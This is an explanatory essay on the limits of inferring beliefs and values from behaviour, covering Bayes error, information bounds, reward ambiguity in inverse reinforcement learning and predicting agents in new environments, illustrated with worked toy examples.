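# How accurately beliefs and values can be inferred from behaviour, and what sets the limit

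## What an accuracy ceiling is and where it can come from

Inferring beliefs, goals and values from behaviour means using an agent's actions to work out what inside it helped produce them. The agent can be a person, an animal or a piece of software that acts, and the observer sees only its actions. Psychologists study how people do this to one another, economists infer preferences from purchases, and engineers who build AI agents want to know what goals their systems are pursuing. There is a fair amount of mathematics on how often such guesses can be right and what stops them from being right more often.

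A woman hurries to a pharmacy at a quarter to six to fetch medicine for a neighbour. Her *goal* is to get the medicine. She hurries because of her *belief* that the shop shuts at six. A belief is something a person takes to be true with some degree of confidence. She runs the errand because of a *value*, which is something a person treats as good or bad across many situations. She may care about the people who live near her, or think that people should keep promises. A passer-by who sees her come out with a paper bag can infer her goal almost at once. Her belief is harder to infer, since she may always walk fast, and her value is harder still.

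"Hidden state" refers to all three and is written Y below. The hidden state influences the behaviour, X, from which the observer makes a guess, Ŷ. This forms a chain, Y → X → Ŷ, in which the observer has access to Y only through X. The observer may be a person, a formula or a trained classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes). Psychologists have a model of how observers infer Y from X, called Bayesian inverse planning. As *AutoToM* (2025) describes it, the observer has a model of how beliefs and goals lead to actions and inverts it to find which mental states could have led to the observed actions.

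An agent may not have a Y worth inferring. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat this as an open question about chatbots and the models behind them. They ask whether a single number, inferred from a model's outputs and read as a degree of belief, helps an observer predict the model's answers to new prompts. They find that it is useful for this in highly capable models. The calculations in this section assume that Y exists and does not change.

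An observer's accuracy often rises for a while and then levels off. The level it reaches is that observer's *plateau*, while the *ceiling* is the highest accuracy that any observer could reach from the same behaviour. Establishing the ceiling takes an argument, because measurements only show the plateaus of particular observers. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) raises the same issue about forecasts of social events, where predictions may disappoint because the methods and data are insufficient or because the phenomenon itself is to some extent unpredictable.

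### Two types of helper

Suppose a population contains two types of agent in equal numbers. Generous agents help a stranger in 80% of encounters and grudging agents in 60%, and each encounter is independent of the others. An observer who knows all this watches one agent in one encounter and must judge which type it is.

If the agent helps, "generous" is the better guess, because generous agents help 80% of the time and grudging ones 60%. If it refuses, "grudging" is better, because grudging agents refuse 40% of the time and generous ones 20%. This rule is right about 80% of the generous agents and 40% of the grudging ones, which makes 60% overall. No other rule does better, because the observer already knows the exact probabilities and one act doesn't separate the types very well.

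If the observer now watches 25 encounters, each act of help multiplies the odds in favour of "generous" by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each refusal halves them. The odds favour "generous" when the agent helps 18 or more times, so the best rule is to guess "generous" in those cases and "grudging" otherwise. A generous agent helps at least 18 times with probability 0.891, and a grudging agent helps 17 times or fewer with probability 0.846. The rule's average accuracy is 0.869, or about 87%.

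If both types instead help 70% of the time, every possible record of encounters is equally likely to come from either type. One type might help out of sympathy and the other for the sake of its reputation, but their behaviour would not reveal the difference. The odds stay even, and the observer is right half the time, whether after one act, 25 or a million.

| Encounters watched | Best possible accuracy, types that help 80% and 60% | Best possible accuracy, types that both help 70% |
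|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% |
| 25 | 87% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Noise makes the 80% and 60% types hard to tell apart at first. A grudging agent can look generous for a while by chance, but this becomes less likely over more encounters. The type is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited behavioural data would reveal it. More encounters would not help distinguish the 70% types, so the type is not identifiable from this behaviour.

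"More data" here means a longer record of each agent. It can also mean more agents already labelled by type, which a classifier learns from. The observer in the toy case doesn't need these labels because it knows the helping rates from the start. Longer records raise the ceiling when the types differ in behaviour, whereas more labelled agents only bring a learner closer to the ceiling.

### Bayes accuracy

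Statisticians call this ceiling the *Bayes accuracy*, and one minus this accuracy the *Bayes error rate*. An *ideal observer* knows how each hidden state produces behaviour and applies Bayes' rule exactly. It reaches the ceiling by always naming the most probable hidden state given the record.

No method is right more often than always naming the most probable state. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of this for forecasts of the next item in a sequence, and the same proof applies to hidden states. Any method gives each state some probability of being named after a given record. The chance of being right is then an average of the states' true probabilities, weighted by the probability of naming each one, and it cannot exceed the largest of those true probabilities. Always naming the most probable state reaches that maximum. In the toy case,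 "generous" has probability 4/7 after one act of help. An observer who says "generous" four times out of seven after such an act is right 51% of the time, compared with 57% for one who always says it.

An accuracy ceiling can be high even when behaviour reveals little about the agent. If 90% of the population is generous and the 80% and 60% rates stay the same, an agent who refuses is still more likely to be generous than grudging. The best rule is therefore to ignore the single act and always guess "generous". This is right 90% of the time but never identifies a grudging agent. Accuracy figures are meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of guessing without observing any behaviour.

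The ceiling also depends on which record is used, though people disagree about how to describe this. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) studied a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict life outcomes. One task was to predict children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey features gathered by age nine. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues split the error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is the spread of outcomes among children who are "observationally identical", meaning they share every recorded answer. *Learning error* is the difference between the model's prediction and the true average for such a group.

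They then interviewed 40 of the families. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. During the term those grades covered, he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey taken when he was nine could have captured that. They argue that a better algorithm can reduce only learning error, while irreducible error changes only if the task changes, for example by using different features or predicting a different outcome.

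Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that error should be called "irreducible" only relative to the information collected. In the toy case, for example, an error of 40% is irreducible for an observer who sees one act, but the error falls to 13% for one who sees 25. They also argue that nobody can know how close a method has come to the practical ceiling, since nobody knows what will become measurable. That seems right for human lives, because there is no end to the things one might measure. For a fixed record, however, the ceiling is a definite number, even if it is hard to calculate, and in the toy case anyone can calculate it.

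### What behaviour carries, in bits

Accuracy is a coarse measure, as the 90% example shows, and information theory offers a finer one. The *entropy* of the hidden state, H(Y), is the observer's uncertainty before seeing any behaviour. It equals the sum of −p·log2(p) over the possible states, where p is the probability of each. Two equally common states have an entropy of one bit, and K equally common states have an entropy of log2(K) bits. The *conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the observer's average uncertainty after seeing the behaviour. The *mutual information*, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the state, on average.

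An observer who thinks an agent is equally likely to be the 80% type or the 60% type starts with one bit of uncertainty. In one encounter, the agent helps in 70% of cases, which moves the probabilities to 4/7 for the 80% type and 3/7 for the 60% type, with an entropy of 0.985 bits. It refuses in the other 30%, which moves them to 1/3 and 2/3, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. The weighted average of the two entropies is 0.965 bits, so a single act gives the observer 0.035 bits of information on average. For the types that both help 70% of the time, it gives none.

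The 25 acts together yield less than 25 times as much information as one act. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) state in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that if the acts are independent of one another once the hidden state is fixed, their total information is at most the sum of what each provides alone. Here that sum is 0.87 bits, but the true figure is about 0.56 because later acts partly repeat what earlier ones had already shown.

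The independence condition matters a good deal because a sequence of acts can be close to decisive even when each act alone is uninformative. For example, one type might alternate between helping and refusing, starting at random, while another decides by coin toss each time. Both types help half the time, so a single act doesn't distinguish them, but an observer who sees ten acts in a row can tell them apart with 99.9% accuracy.

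Suppose, though, that the record of those ten acts shows only how many times the agent helped. The best possible accuracy drops to 88%, and no later analysis of the totals can recover the difference. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, which states that in the chain Y → X → Ŷ, I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;X). A guess cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the behaviour did, and no summary, encoding or filter along the way can add any. Some summaries lose no information about the hidden state. For the 80% and 60% types, the total is all an observer needs, because the order of the acts is pure chance.

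*Fano's inequality* connects bits to accuracy. For K possible states, an observer with error rate e must satisfy

H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e·log2(K−1),

where h(e) = −e·log2(e) − (1−e)·log2(1−e) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e. Scarlett and Cevher explain the right-hand side as the cost of clearing up the observer's remaining doubt in two steps. Ask first whether the guess is correct, which settles at most h(e) bits. When the guess is wrong, a fraction e of the time, K−1 candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most log2(K−1) bits. This bounds the uncertainty that remains given the guess. By the data processing inequality the uncertainty given the behaviour is no larger, so the bound covers that too.

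With two types, the last term is zero. One act leaves 0.965 bits of uncertainty, so h(e) must be at least 0.965. The error rate is therefore at least 39%, which caps accuracy at 61%, while the true ceiling is 60%. After 25 acts, the cap is 91% and the true ceiling is 87%.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose there are four equally common hidden states, and behaviour reveals only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Behaviour then carries one of the two bits needed to identify the state. Fano's inequality allows an accuracy of up to 81%, but the observer has to guess between two equally likely states and is right 50% of the time. Reaching 81% would require a different pattern, in which, given the behaviour, one state has a probability of 81% and the other three share the rest equally. So the number of bits behaviour carries doesn't determine how accurately the state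 can be inferred, and a cap from Fano's inequality can be far above any attainable accuracy.

A worse problem arises when nobody knows the probabilities and researchers have to estimate the entropy from data. A well-known line of work does this for human movement. Its main result, as Xu and colleagues recount it, is that a mobile phone user's next location is predictable up to 93% of the time. The method measures how far a record of movements can be compressed and uses Fano's inequality to turn the result into a limit on accuracy. In *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility*, Han, Sun and Zheng (2018) applied an improved version to drivers' choices of road and got a limit of about 82%, but a neural network had already reached 87.8% on the same data. They attribute the error to the slow convergence of compression. The trips averaged about 35 road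 segments, and when records this short are drawn from a large number of possible roads, the entropy estimate is too high and the limit is therefore too low. The true ceiling is always at least as high as any accuracy achieved on fresh cases, but an estimated ceiling may be wrong.

### Five sources of error

Most real observers don't know the helping rates, or their equivalent, and have to learn from examples, which adds further sources of error. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the Bayes risk, the lowest average error that any rule could have, and bound the excess above it by three terms, for the limits of the model, the limits of the sample and failures in training. Bottou and Bousquet were already calling the trade-off between model limits and sample limits "well known" in 2008, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) recounts. The Bayes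 risk, the three terms and faulty labels give five sources of error: overlap in behaviour, a model class that is too weak, too few labelled examples, failed training, and unreliable labels.

The toy case has so far shown both forms of overlap: noise, which longer records remove, and identical behaviour, which they don't. Overlap sets the ceiling, and the other four factors explain why an observer can score below it.

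A model class is the set of rules a learner can choose from, and it may not include the right one. For example, suppose an observer can check only whether an agent helped in more than half of its encounters. This observer tells the 80% and 60% types apart correctly 60% of the time after one act and 63% after five. Its accuracy then falls to 58% after 25 acts and 51% after 100, even as the ceiling climbs towards 100%, because nearly every agent of either type has by then helped more than half the time. Jiao and colleagues call the shortfall from the ceiling *approximation error*. Some researchers describe the same limit in terms of the data, and call the information that a given class of models can extract *usable information*.

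Even when the class of rules includes the right one, the learner has to find it from examples. Suppose it sees one labelled act from a generous agent and one from a grudging agent, and has to work out which response to a stranger goes with which type. With probability 0.32, the generous agent helps and the grudging one refuses, and the learner picks up the correct rule. With probability 0.12, the reverse happens and it learns the rule backwards. Otherwise both agents do the same thing and the learner has to guess at random. Its average accuracy on a new agent's single act is 52%, and the gap between this and the 60% ceiling is *statistical error*. More labelled agents reduce this error, and in the scheme of Lundberg and colleagues the number of training cases affects only learning error.

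Training can also fail when the model class and the examples are both good enough. A classifier searches for its rule by adjusting itself step by step, and the search can stop at the wrong rule. Suppose a learner with 25 acts per agent should move its cutoff up to 18 acts of help but gets stuck at 15. It is then right 70% of the time instead of 87%. Jiao and colleagues define this *optimization error* as the gap, measured on the training examples, between the error of the rule that training found and the lowest error that any rule in the class could achieve.

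The remaining source, and the easiest to forget, is error in the labels against which a researcher scores an observer. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the ideal observer with 25 acts agrees with the label only about 80% of the time, and even an infallible observer would score 90%. Yan and Rahal's decomposition has a separate term for a related loss, which is how much worse a model becomes when it is trained on a badly measured outcome. Jiao and colleagues' scheme includes label errors in the Bayes risk, because that risk is relative to whatever labels the data contain, so bad labels can be mistaken for overlap in behaviour.

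A plateau alone isn't enough to identify which of these causes is at work. Suppose an observer distinguishing the 80% and 60% types levels off at about 70%. It may be an ideal observer with five acts per agent. It may have 25 acts per agent but a design that can take in only the first five. Its cutoff may be 15 because the search got stuck there, or because the sample of labelled agents was unlucky. Or it may be ideal, with 25 acts per agent, but the researcher may be scoring it against labels of which 23% are wrong. All these cases give the same score but need very different remedies. The bound of Jiao and colleagues doesn't help identify the cause either, since it only limits how large the excess error can be.

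Published accuracy plateaus have the same uncertainty. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) report that their best classifier identified the moral outlook assigned to an AI agent only 34.0% of the time. They leave open whether the limit comes from that kind of classifier or from the behaviour.

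## Different beliefs and values that produce the same behaviour

The earlier example, in which no observer can tell apart two types of agent who both help 70% of the time, was artificial. The same problem arises naturally when a choice depends on both a belief and a value, because a change in one can offset a change in the other.

Ada and Ben decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Each carries one when p·L is greater than c, where p is the probability that person gives to rain, L is how much that person dislikes getting wet, and c is the trouble of carrying the umbrella that day, on the same scale as L. Ada believes the chance of rain is 0.2 but hates getting wet, so her L is 10. Ben believes the chance is 0.8 and minds getting wet much less, so his L is 2.5. Both products equal 2, so Ada and Ben both take an umbrella when c is below 2 and leave it at home when c is above 2.

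An observer who watches them on a million mornings, at every possible cost, learns that p·L is 2. That rules out many combinations, such as a belief p of 0.2 with an L of 5, but any p above zero still fits if L is 2/p. Outside knowledge can narrow the range further. For instance, if nobody's L exceeds 20, p must be at least 0.1. A hidden state is *partially identifiable* when unlimited data would narrow it to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

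As with the 70% types, an observer who sees only the umbrellas can only guess between Ada and Ben. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, the difference between them doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to predict.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, though. Suppose the chance of rain really is 0.2 and carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1. Ada and Ben both carry it. Ada is right to, since she avoids an expected loss of 2. Ben avoids an expected loss of only 0.5, so a friend could help him by showing him the forecast.

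### A bet on rain

A different kind of choice might distinguish them. Suppose a bookmaker offers each of them a ticket that costs q euros and pays one euro if it rains. If a euro is worth the same to them in any weather, each buys the ticket when their p is greater than q. At a price of 0.5 euros, Ben buys and Ada refuses. By varying the price, the observer can find each person's p and then calculate their L as 2/p.

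This depends on a euro being worth the same in any weather. Suppose a euro is always worth one unit to Ben, but Ada takes a taxi when it rains, so a euro is worth 4 units to her in rain and 0.25 in dry weather. If she buys the ticket and it rains, she gains 1−q euros, which adds 0.2 × 4 × (1−q), or 0.8(1−q), to her expected utility. If it stays dry, she loses q euros, which subtracts 0.8 × 0.25 × q, or 0.2q. Ben's expected gain and loss are the same as hers, so Ada now buys at any price below 0.8, as he does.

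Decision theorists call this *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the worth of a prize depends on which state of the world the person receives it in. The example generalises because expected utility is a sum, over the possible states, of probability times utility, and only these products affect a choice. Ada's probability of rain is a quarter of Ben's, but her utilities in rain are four times his. Her probability of dry weather is four times his, but her utilities in dry weather are a quarter of his, so the products are the same for both of them.

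The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. These probabilities are unique only if a prize has the same utility in every state. The axioms cannot establish that it does, because they are about choices. Ada and Ben make the same choices, so if one satisfies the axioms, the other does too.

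Edi Karni and other economists have therefore looked for evidence beyond ordinary choices, such as what a person would choose if she knew the chance of rain. Suppose a forecaster whom Ada and Ben trust completely tells them that the chance is 50%. Ada will now carry the umbrella if the inconvenience is at most 5, and Ben only if it is at most 1.25. This difference shows that Ada minds the rain more, assuming that the forecast entirely replaces their old beliefs and doesn't affect how much they mind the rain.

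| Test | Ada (belief 0.2, L = 10) | Ben (belief 0.8, L = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which the person carries the umbrella | 2 | 2 |
| Highest ticket price, if money is worth the same to both in any weather | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Highest ticket price, if Ada values money more in rain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Highest umbrella cost after a trusted forecast of 50% | 5 | 1.25 |

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what an agent will do in new environments when its beliefs are uncertain in this way. They point to earlier work on the problem in decision theory, including Savage's, and in inverse reinforcement learning.

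### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, R, which assigns a number to each situation, or *state*, an agent can be in. A program then learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer sees the policy and tries to infer R, which stands for what the agent values. Researchers usually assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world, so it has no false beliefs for the observer to infer.

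Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. Let V(s) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. A reward function fits if, in every state, the policy's action leads to next states with at least as high an average V as any other action does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this condition as

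(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_π is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and P_a is the same matrix when the agent always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the vector of all the V(s). Each inequality rules out some reward functions, but many usually satisfy all of them. R = 0 always does, because every policy then earns the same total reward.

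Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call *degeneracy*. They suggest choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a single reward function, but the agent's behaviour fits the other candidates just as well.

One large family of rival reward functions comes from *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had studied a year earlier. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add a bonus to every step from a state s to a state s′:

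R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

If Φ is bounded, every term after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. All paths from the same starting point therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the best path under R is still the best under R′.

Suppose the woman who goes to the pharmacy walks through a park on the way. Under one reward function, she is rewarded only for reaching the pharmacy. A second function, with γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to 5 in the park and 0 elsewhere, also adds 4.5 when she enters the park, subtracts 0.5 for each step she lingers there, and subtracts 5 when she leaves. If she walks straight through, the discounted changes sum to 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If she stays in the park for ever, the discounted losses of 0.5 sum to 4.5, which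 cancels the bonus for entering. An observer who chose the second function might conclude that she likes entering parks and hates leaving them, but her walks support that function no more than the first.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that these changes, along with multiplying all rewards by a positive number, are the only ones that preserve the best policy in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other kinds of data, such as people's judgements about which of two courses of action is better. It describes exactly how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data of each kind.

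### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer can remove part of the ambiguity by watching the same agent in different environments. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* is the ambiguity between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in every environment. They attach rewards only to states, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the agent's behaviour. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in this way, and Amin and Singh regard the choice between them as superficial. *Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity that remains because the observer has not watched the agent in the right environments.

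One example is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may give a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this maze, but the experimenter can test them by moving the walls. If the agent then goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, y must be rewarding, and the distances help to show how its reward compares with that of x.

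An experimenter who could set up any environment would need surprisingly few to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first divide the states into pairs and let the agent choose, in each pair, between staying in one state and moving to the other, which shows which state is at least as rewarding. Repeating this with the chosen states halves the candidates each round, so it takes seven rounds to find the best of 128 states and at most seven more to find the worst.

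For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1−α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. The state's reward is then 1−α, on a scale where the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. Each round halves the range in which α can lie, and the experimenter can test all the states at once, so another seven rounds fix every reward to within 0.01, for a total of at most 21 rounds. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error.

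The gamble resembles the bet on rain, but here the experimenter sets the odds, and Amin and Singh assume that the agent knows them and always acts optimally. A different belief about the odds therefore cannot offset a difference in value.

Their result is compatible with the one on potential shaping because they attach rewards to states alone. Potential shaping produces rival reward functions that no environment can separate, but its bonus depends on both the start and the end of a step, unless Φ is the same everywhere, in which case the bonus is a constant. If people can care about the steps themselves, such as entering or leaving a park, no environment can distinguish the two accounts of the woman's walk.

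Real experimenters can't set up just any environment either. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls, in mazes of 100 squares where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 mazes with ten settings of Ng and Russell's method, inferring the rewards from one maze at a time. Even for the best combination of maze and settings, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. Their own method chooses each new maze to maximise the number of remaining reward functions it is guaranteed to rule out. They prove that such a greedy rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. A sequel, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also uses multiple tasks to remove the ambiguity. It points out that an earlier scheme in which a person and a machine cooperate still leaves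 the reward ambiguous, because they share a single environment.

### When the agent makes mistakes

People don't always act optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming optimal behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both. The paper assumes the observer already knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state of it, so further observation can't help.

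Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. The natural response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of it.

The reasonable explanation of the woman's trip to the pharmacy is that she wants her neighbour to have the medicine and goes about it sensibly, with the usual human failings. But other explanations fit everything she does equally well. Perhaps she wants nothing, and her planner just produces these actions. Perhaps she is perfectly rational and wants only to perform each action as she performs it. Or perhaps she hates each of these actions, and her planner always picks whichever available action she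 hates most.

These odd explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be. If a program specifies a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour, adding one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function produces that behaviour. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than a bare description of the behaviour. Any of the odd explanations can be built by adding a few short instructions to that description, which makes them only slightly more complex.

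In another rival explanation, the woman wants her neighbour to go without medicine, but her planner does the opposite of what would serve her wishes. These two reversals of the reasonable explanation cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, and they make the program only slightly longer. Preferring the simpler explanation therefore barely helps in deciding whether she wishes her neighbour well or ill.

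These results assume a reasonable programming language, since Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language. One could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single character "0" and all others are very long, but that would just build the answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the odd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the odd ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to give the size of effects like this in every situation. Cultures and individuals also differ in what they judge rational, so choosing one explanation adds information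 that the behaviour doesn't contain. The conjecture seems plausible, but someone might yet discover a short rule for extracting sensible values from behaviour. Even then, the argument about the double reversal would hold.

A mistake about the sign of a reward function can do a lot of harm. Suppose an assistant acts for someone whose reward function may be either R or −R. Whatever the assistant does, it falls short of the best possible result by some amount under R and by some amount under −R. These two shortfalls add up to the difference between the best and worst possible results under R, so one of them must be at least half that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

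People still judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these *normative assumptions* aren't learned from observation. A mild one is that people tend to act for what they want and not against it. This rules out the idea that the woman wishes her neighbour ill, but not the idea that she only wants to perform the actions she performs, because she would then be getting exactly what she wants. To rule that out, the observer also has to assume something about the kinds of things people value.

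Any method of inferring a reward function from behaviour needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward. In people the true relationship is very complex, so the model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate problem from ambiguity. One common model is *noisy rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people make small mistakes often and big ones rarely. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this model fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly.

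Suppose a man walks to work by a long route because he wrongly believes that the bridge on the short route is closed. He would prefer the short route by one unit of value if he knew the bridge was open. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and correct beliefs considers two possibilities, that the man prefers the short route by one unit or that he prefers the long route by one unit. Under those assumptions, he would take the long route with probability 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Each trip by the long route therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 2.7, and after ten trips the observer favours the wrong answer at odds of 22,000 to 1. Extra data makes this observer increasingly certain of a false conclusion, whereas in the case of Ada and Ben it left the observer undecided.

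### An observer that knows how the agent forgets

An observer with a more detailed model of how an agent goes wrong can use its mistakes as evidence. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, tried this with simulated agents whose false beliefs come from bad memory. The agent starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward only if it goes to the arm at the top with the same object. It can see only the nine squares around it, so it has to look in the room and then remember what was there.

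At every step, the agent loses each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. It forms its belief from the sightings it still has, then chooses the best action given that belief, with a little randomness. When θ is 0, it takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. When θ is 0.4, it looks at the object for longer before leaving. When θ is 0.7, it sometimes goes back to check again, and when θ is 1, it skips the room and guesses.

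The observer infers θ, the agent's rate of forgetting, from the agent's actions. It knows the layout of the maze, the reward, what the agent sees and the rule by which the agent forgets. For each candidate value of θ, the observer simulates many memories the agent might have at that moment. It then works out the belief each memory would produce and how probable that belief would make the agent's latest action. It gives more weight to the values of θ that made the action more probable, and repeats the process at the next step. This also lets the observer track the agent's current belief.

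Zhu and colleagues drew the true θ from the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and the observer initially treated these values as equally likely. They tested each value with five random seeds. After 100 steps, the observer's average estimate differed from the true θ by 0.0087 (standard error 0.0035), less than a tenth of the gap between neighbouring values. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps. In one run where θ was 0.4, the observer still considered 0.6 plausible partway through, because the two rates can lead to similar actions, but later steps resolved the ambiguity. In the extended version of the paper, they also made the agents' actions much more random, and the observer learned more slowly and ended with a larger error.

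So an observer who knows nearly everything else can identify a hidden cause of false beliefs. Similarly, in the umbrella example, an observer who knows that Ada's L is 10 can infer from her limit of 2 that she puts the chance of rain at 0.2. But Zhu and colleagues generated their test agents from the same family of memory models that the observer assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on people or on agents that forget in some other way. They acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents, and that their agent and observer both know how the maze works, which may not be true in practice.

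Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that uses these inferences. It mostly left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told very forgetful ones where to go. Suppose an agent with a perfect memory received a small reward for each visit to the room. It would also go back there, and an observer that considered only different rates of forgetting would infer that it had a bad memory, so the assistant would keep giving it reminders it didn't need.

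## What observed behaviour says about new situations

Explanations that fit everything an agent has done so far can still predict different behaviour in a new situation, as they did for Ada's and Ben's umbrellas once a trusted forecast arrived. An observer who has watched an agent in one environment therefore has to consider rival explanations when predicting what it will do in another. Bellot and colleagues work out how much the observer can still be sure of.

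### World models and grounding

They assume that the agent acts on a *world model*, which they represent as a *structural causal model*. This is a list of rules that each give one variable's value in terms of other variables and unrecorded factors. In a model of a garden, for example, one rule might make the lawn wet if it rains or if the sprinkler runs. An intervention is represented by replacing the rule for the affected variable with a fixed value and leaving the other rules unchanged. Wetting the lawn with a hose overrides the lawn's rule but doesn't change the chance of rain, even though rain and wet lawns are correlated in the records.

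They define a *belief* as any probability statement that follows from the agent's model, such as "this treatment will work with probability 0.8". The model has to match the agent's behaviour, but it need not resemble anything inside the agent.

The observer can't see the agent's model, so they need an assumption that connects it to the data, which Bellot and colleagues call *grounding*. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision it could make there, its model gives each possible result its true probability. A grounded agent can still be wrong about what causes those results. The assumption is plausible for an agent that has learned by trial and error in that environment.

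They also assume that the agent always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. The observer has unlimited records covering every decision in every circumstance, perhaps because the agent explored before settling on a policy. The records include the utility of each result on a scale from 0 to 1.

With all this, the observer can predict the agent's choices in the old environment from the results alone. Watching the choices adds no information, because every model that fits the results implies the same choices. The models can imply different choices only when something changes.

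### Two models of the same patients

Suppose an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The records show which treatment each patient received, whether they did well, and whether their blood pressure was at level 0 or level 1. The treatments don't affect blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1.

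In the records, 40% of patients were at level 1. Among them, treatment B always worked and treatment A worked half the time. Among the other 60%, each treatment worked a third of the time. Overall, B worked for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so a grounded system prefers B before the drug is introduced.

Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit these records exactly. Both divide patients into five equally common types, which nobody can observe.

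| Patient type | Usual level | Does well at usual level | Does well at level 1, Model 1 | Does well at level 1, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B only | A only |
| Share who do well | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

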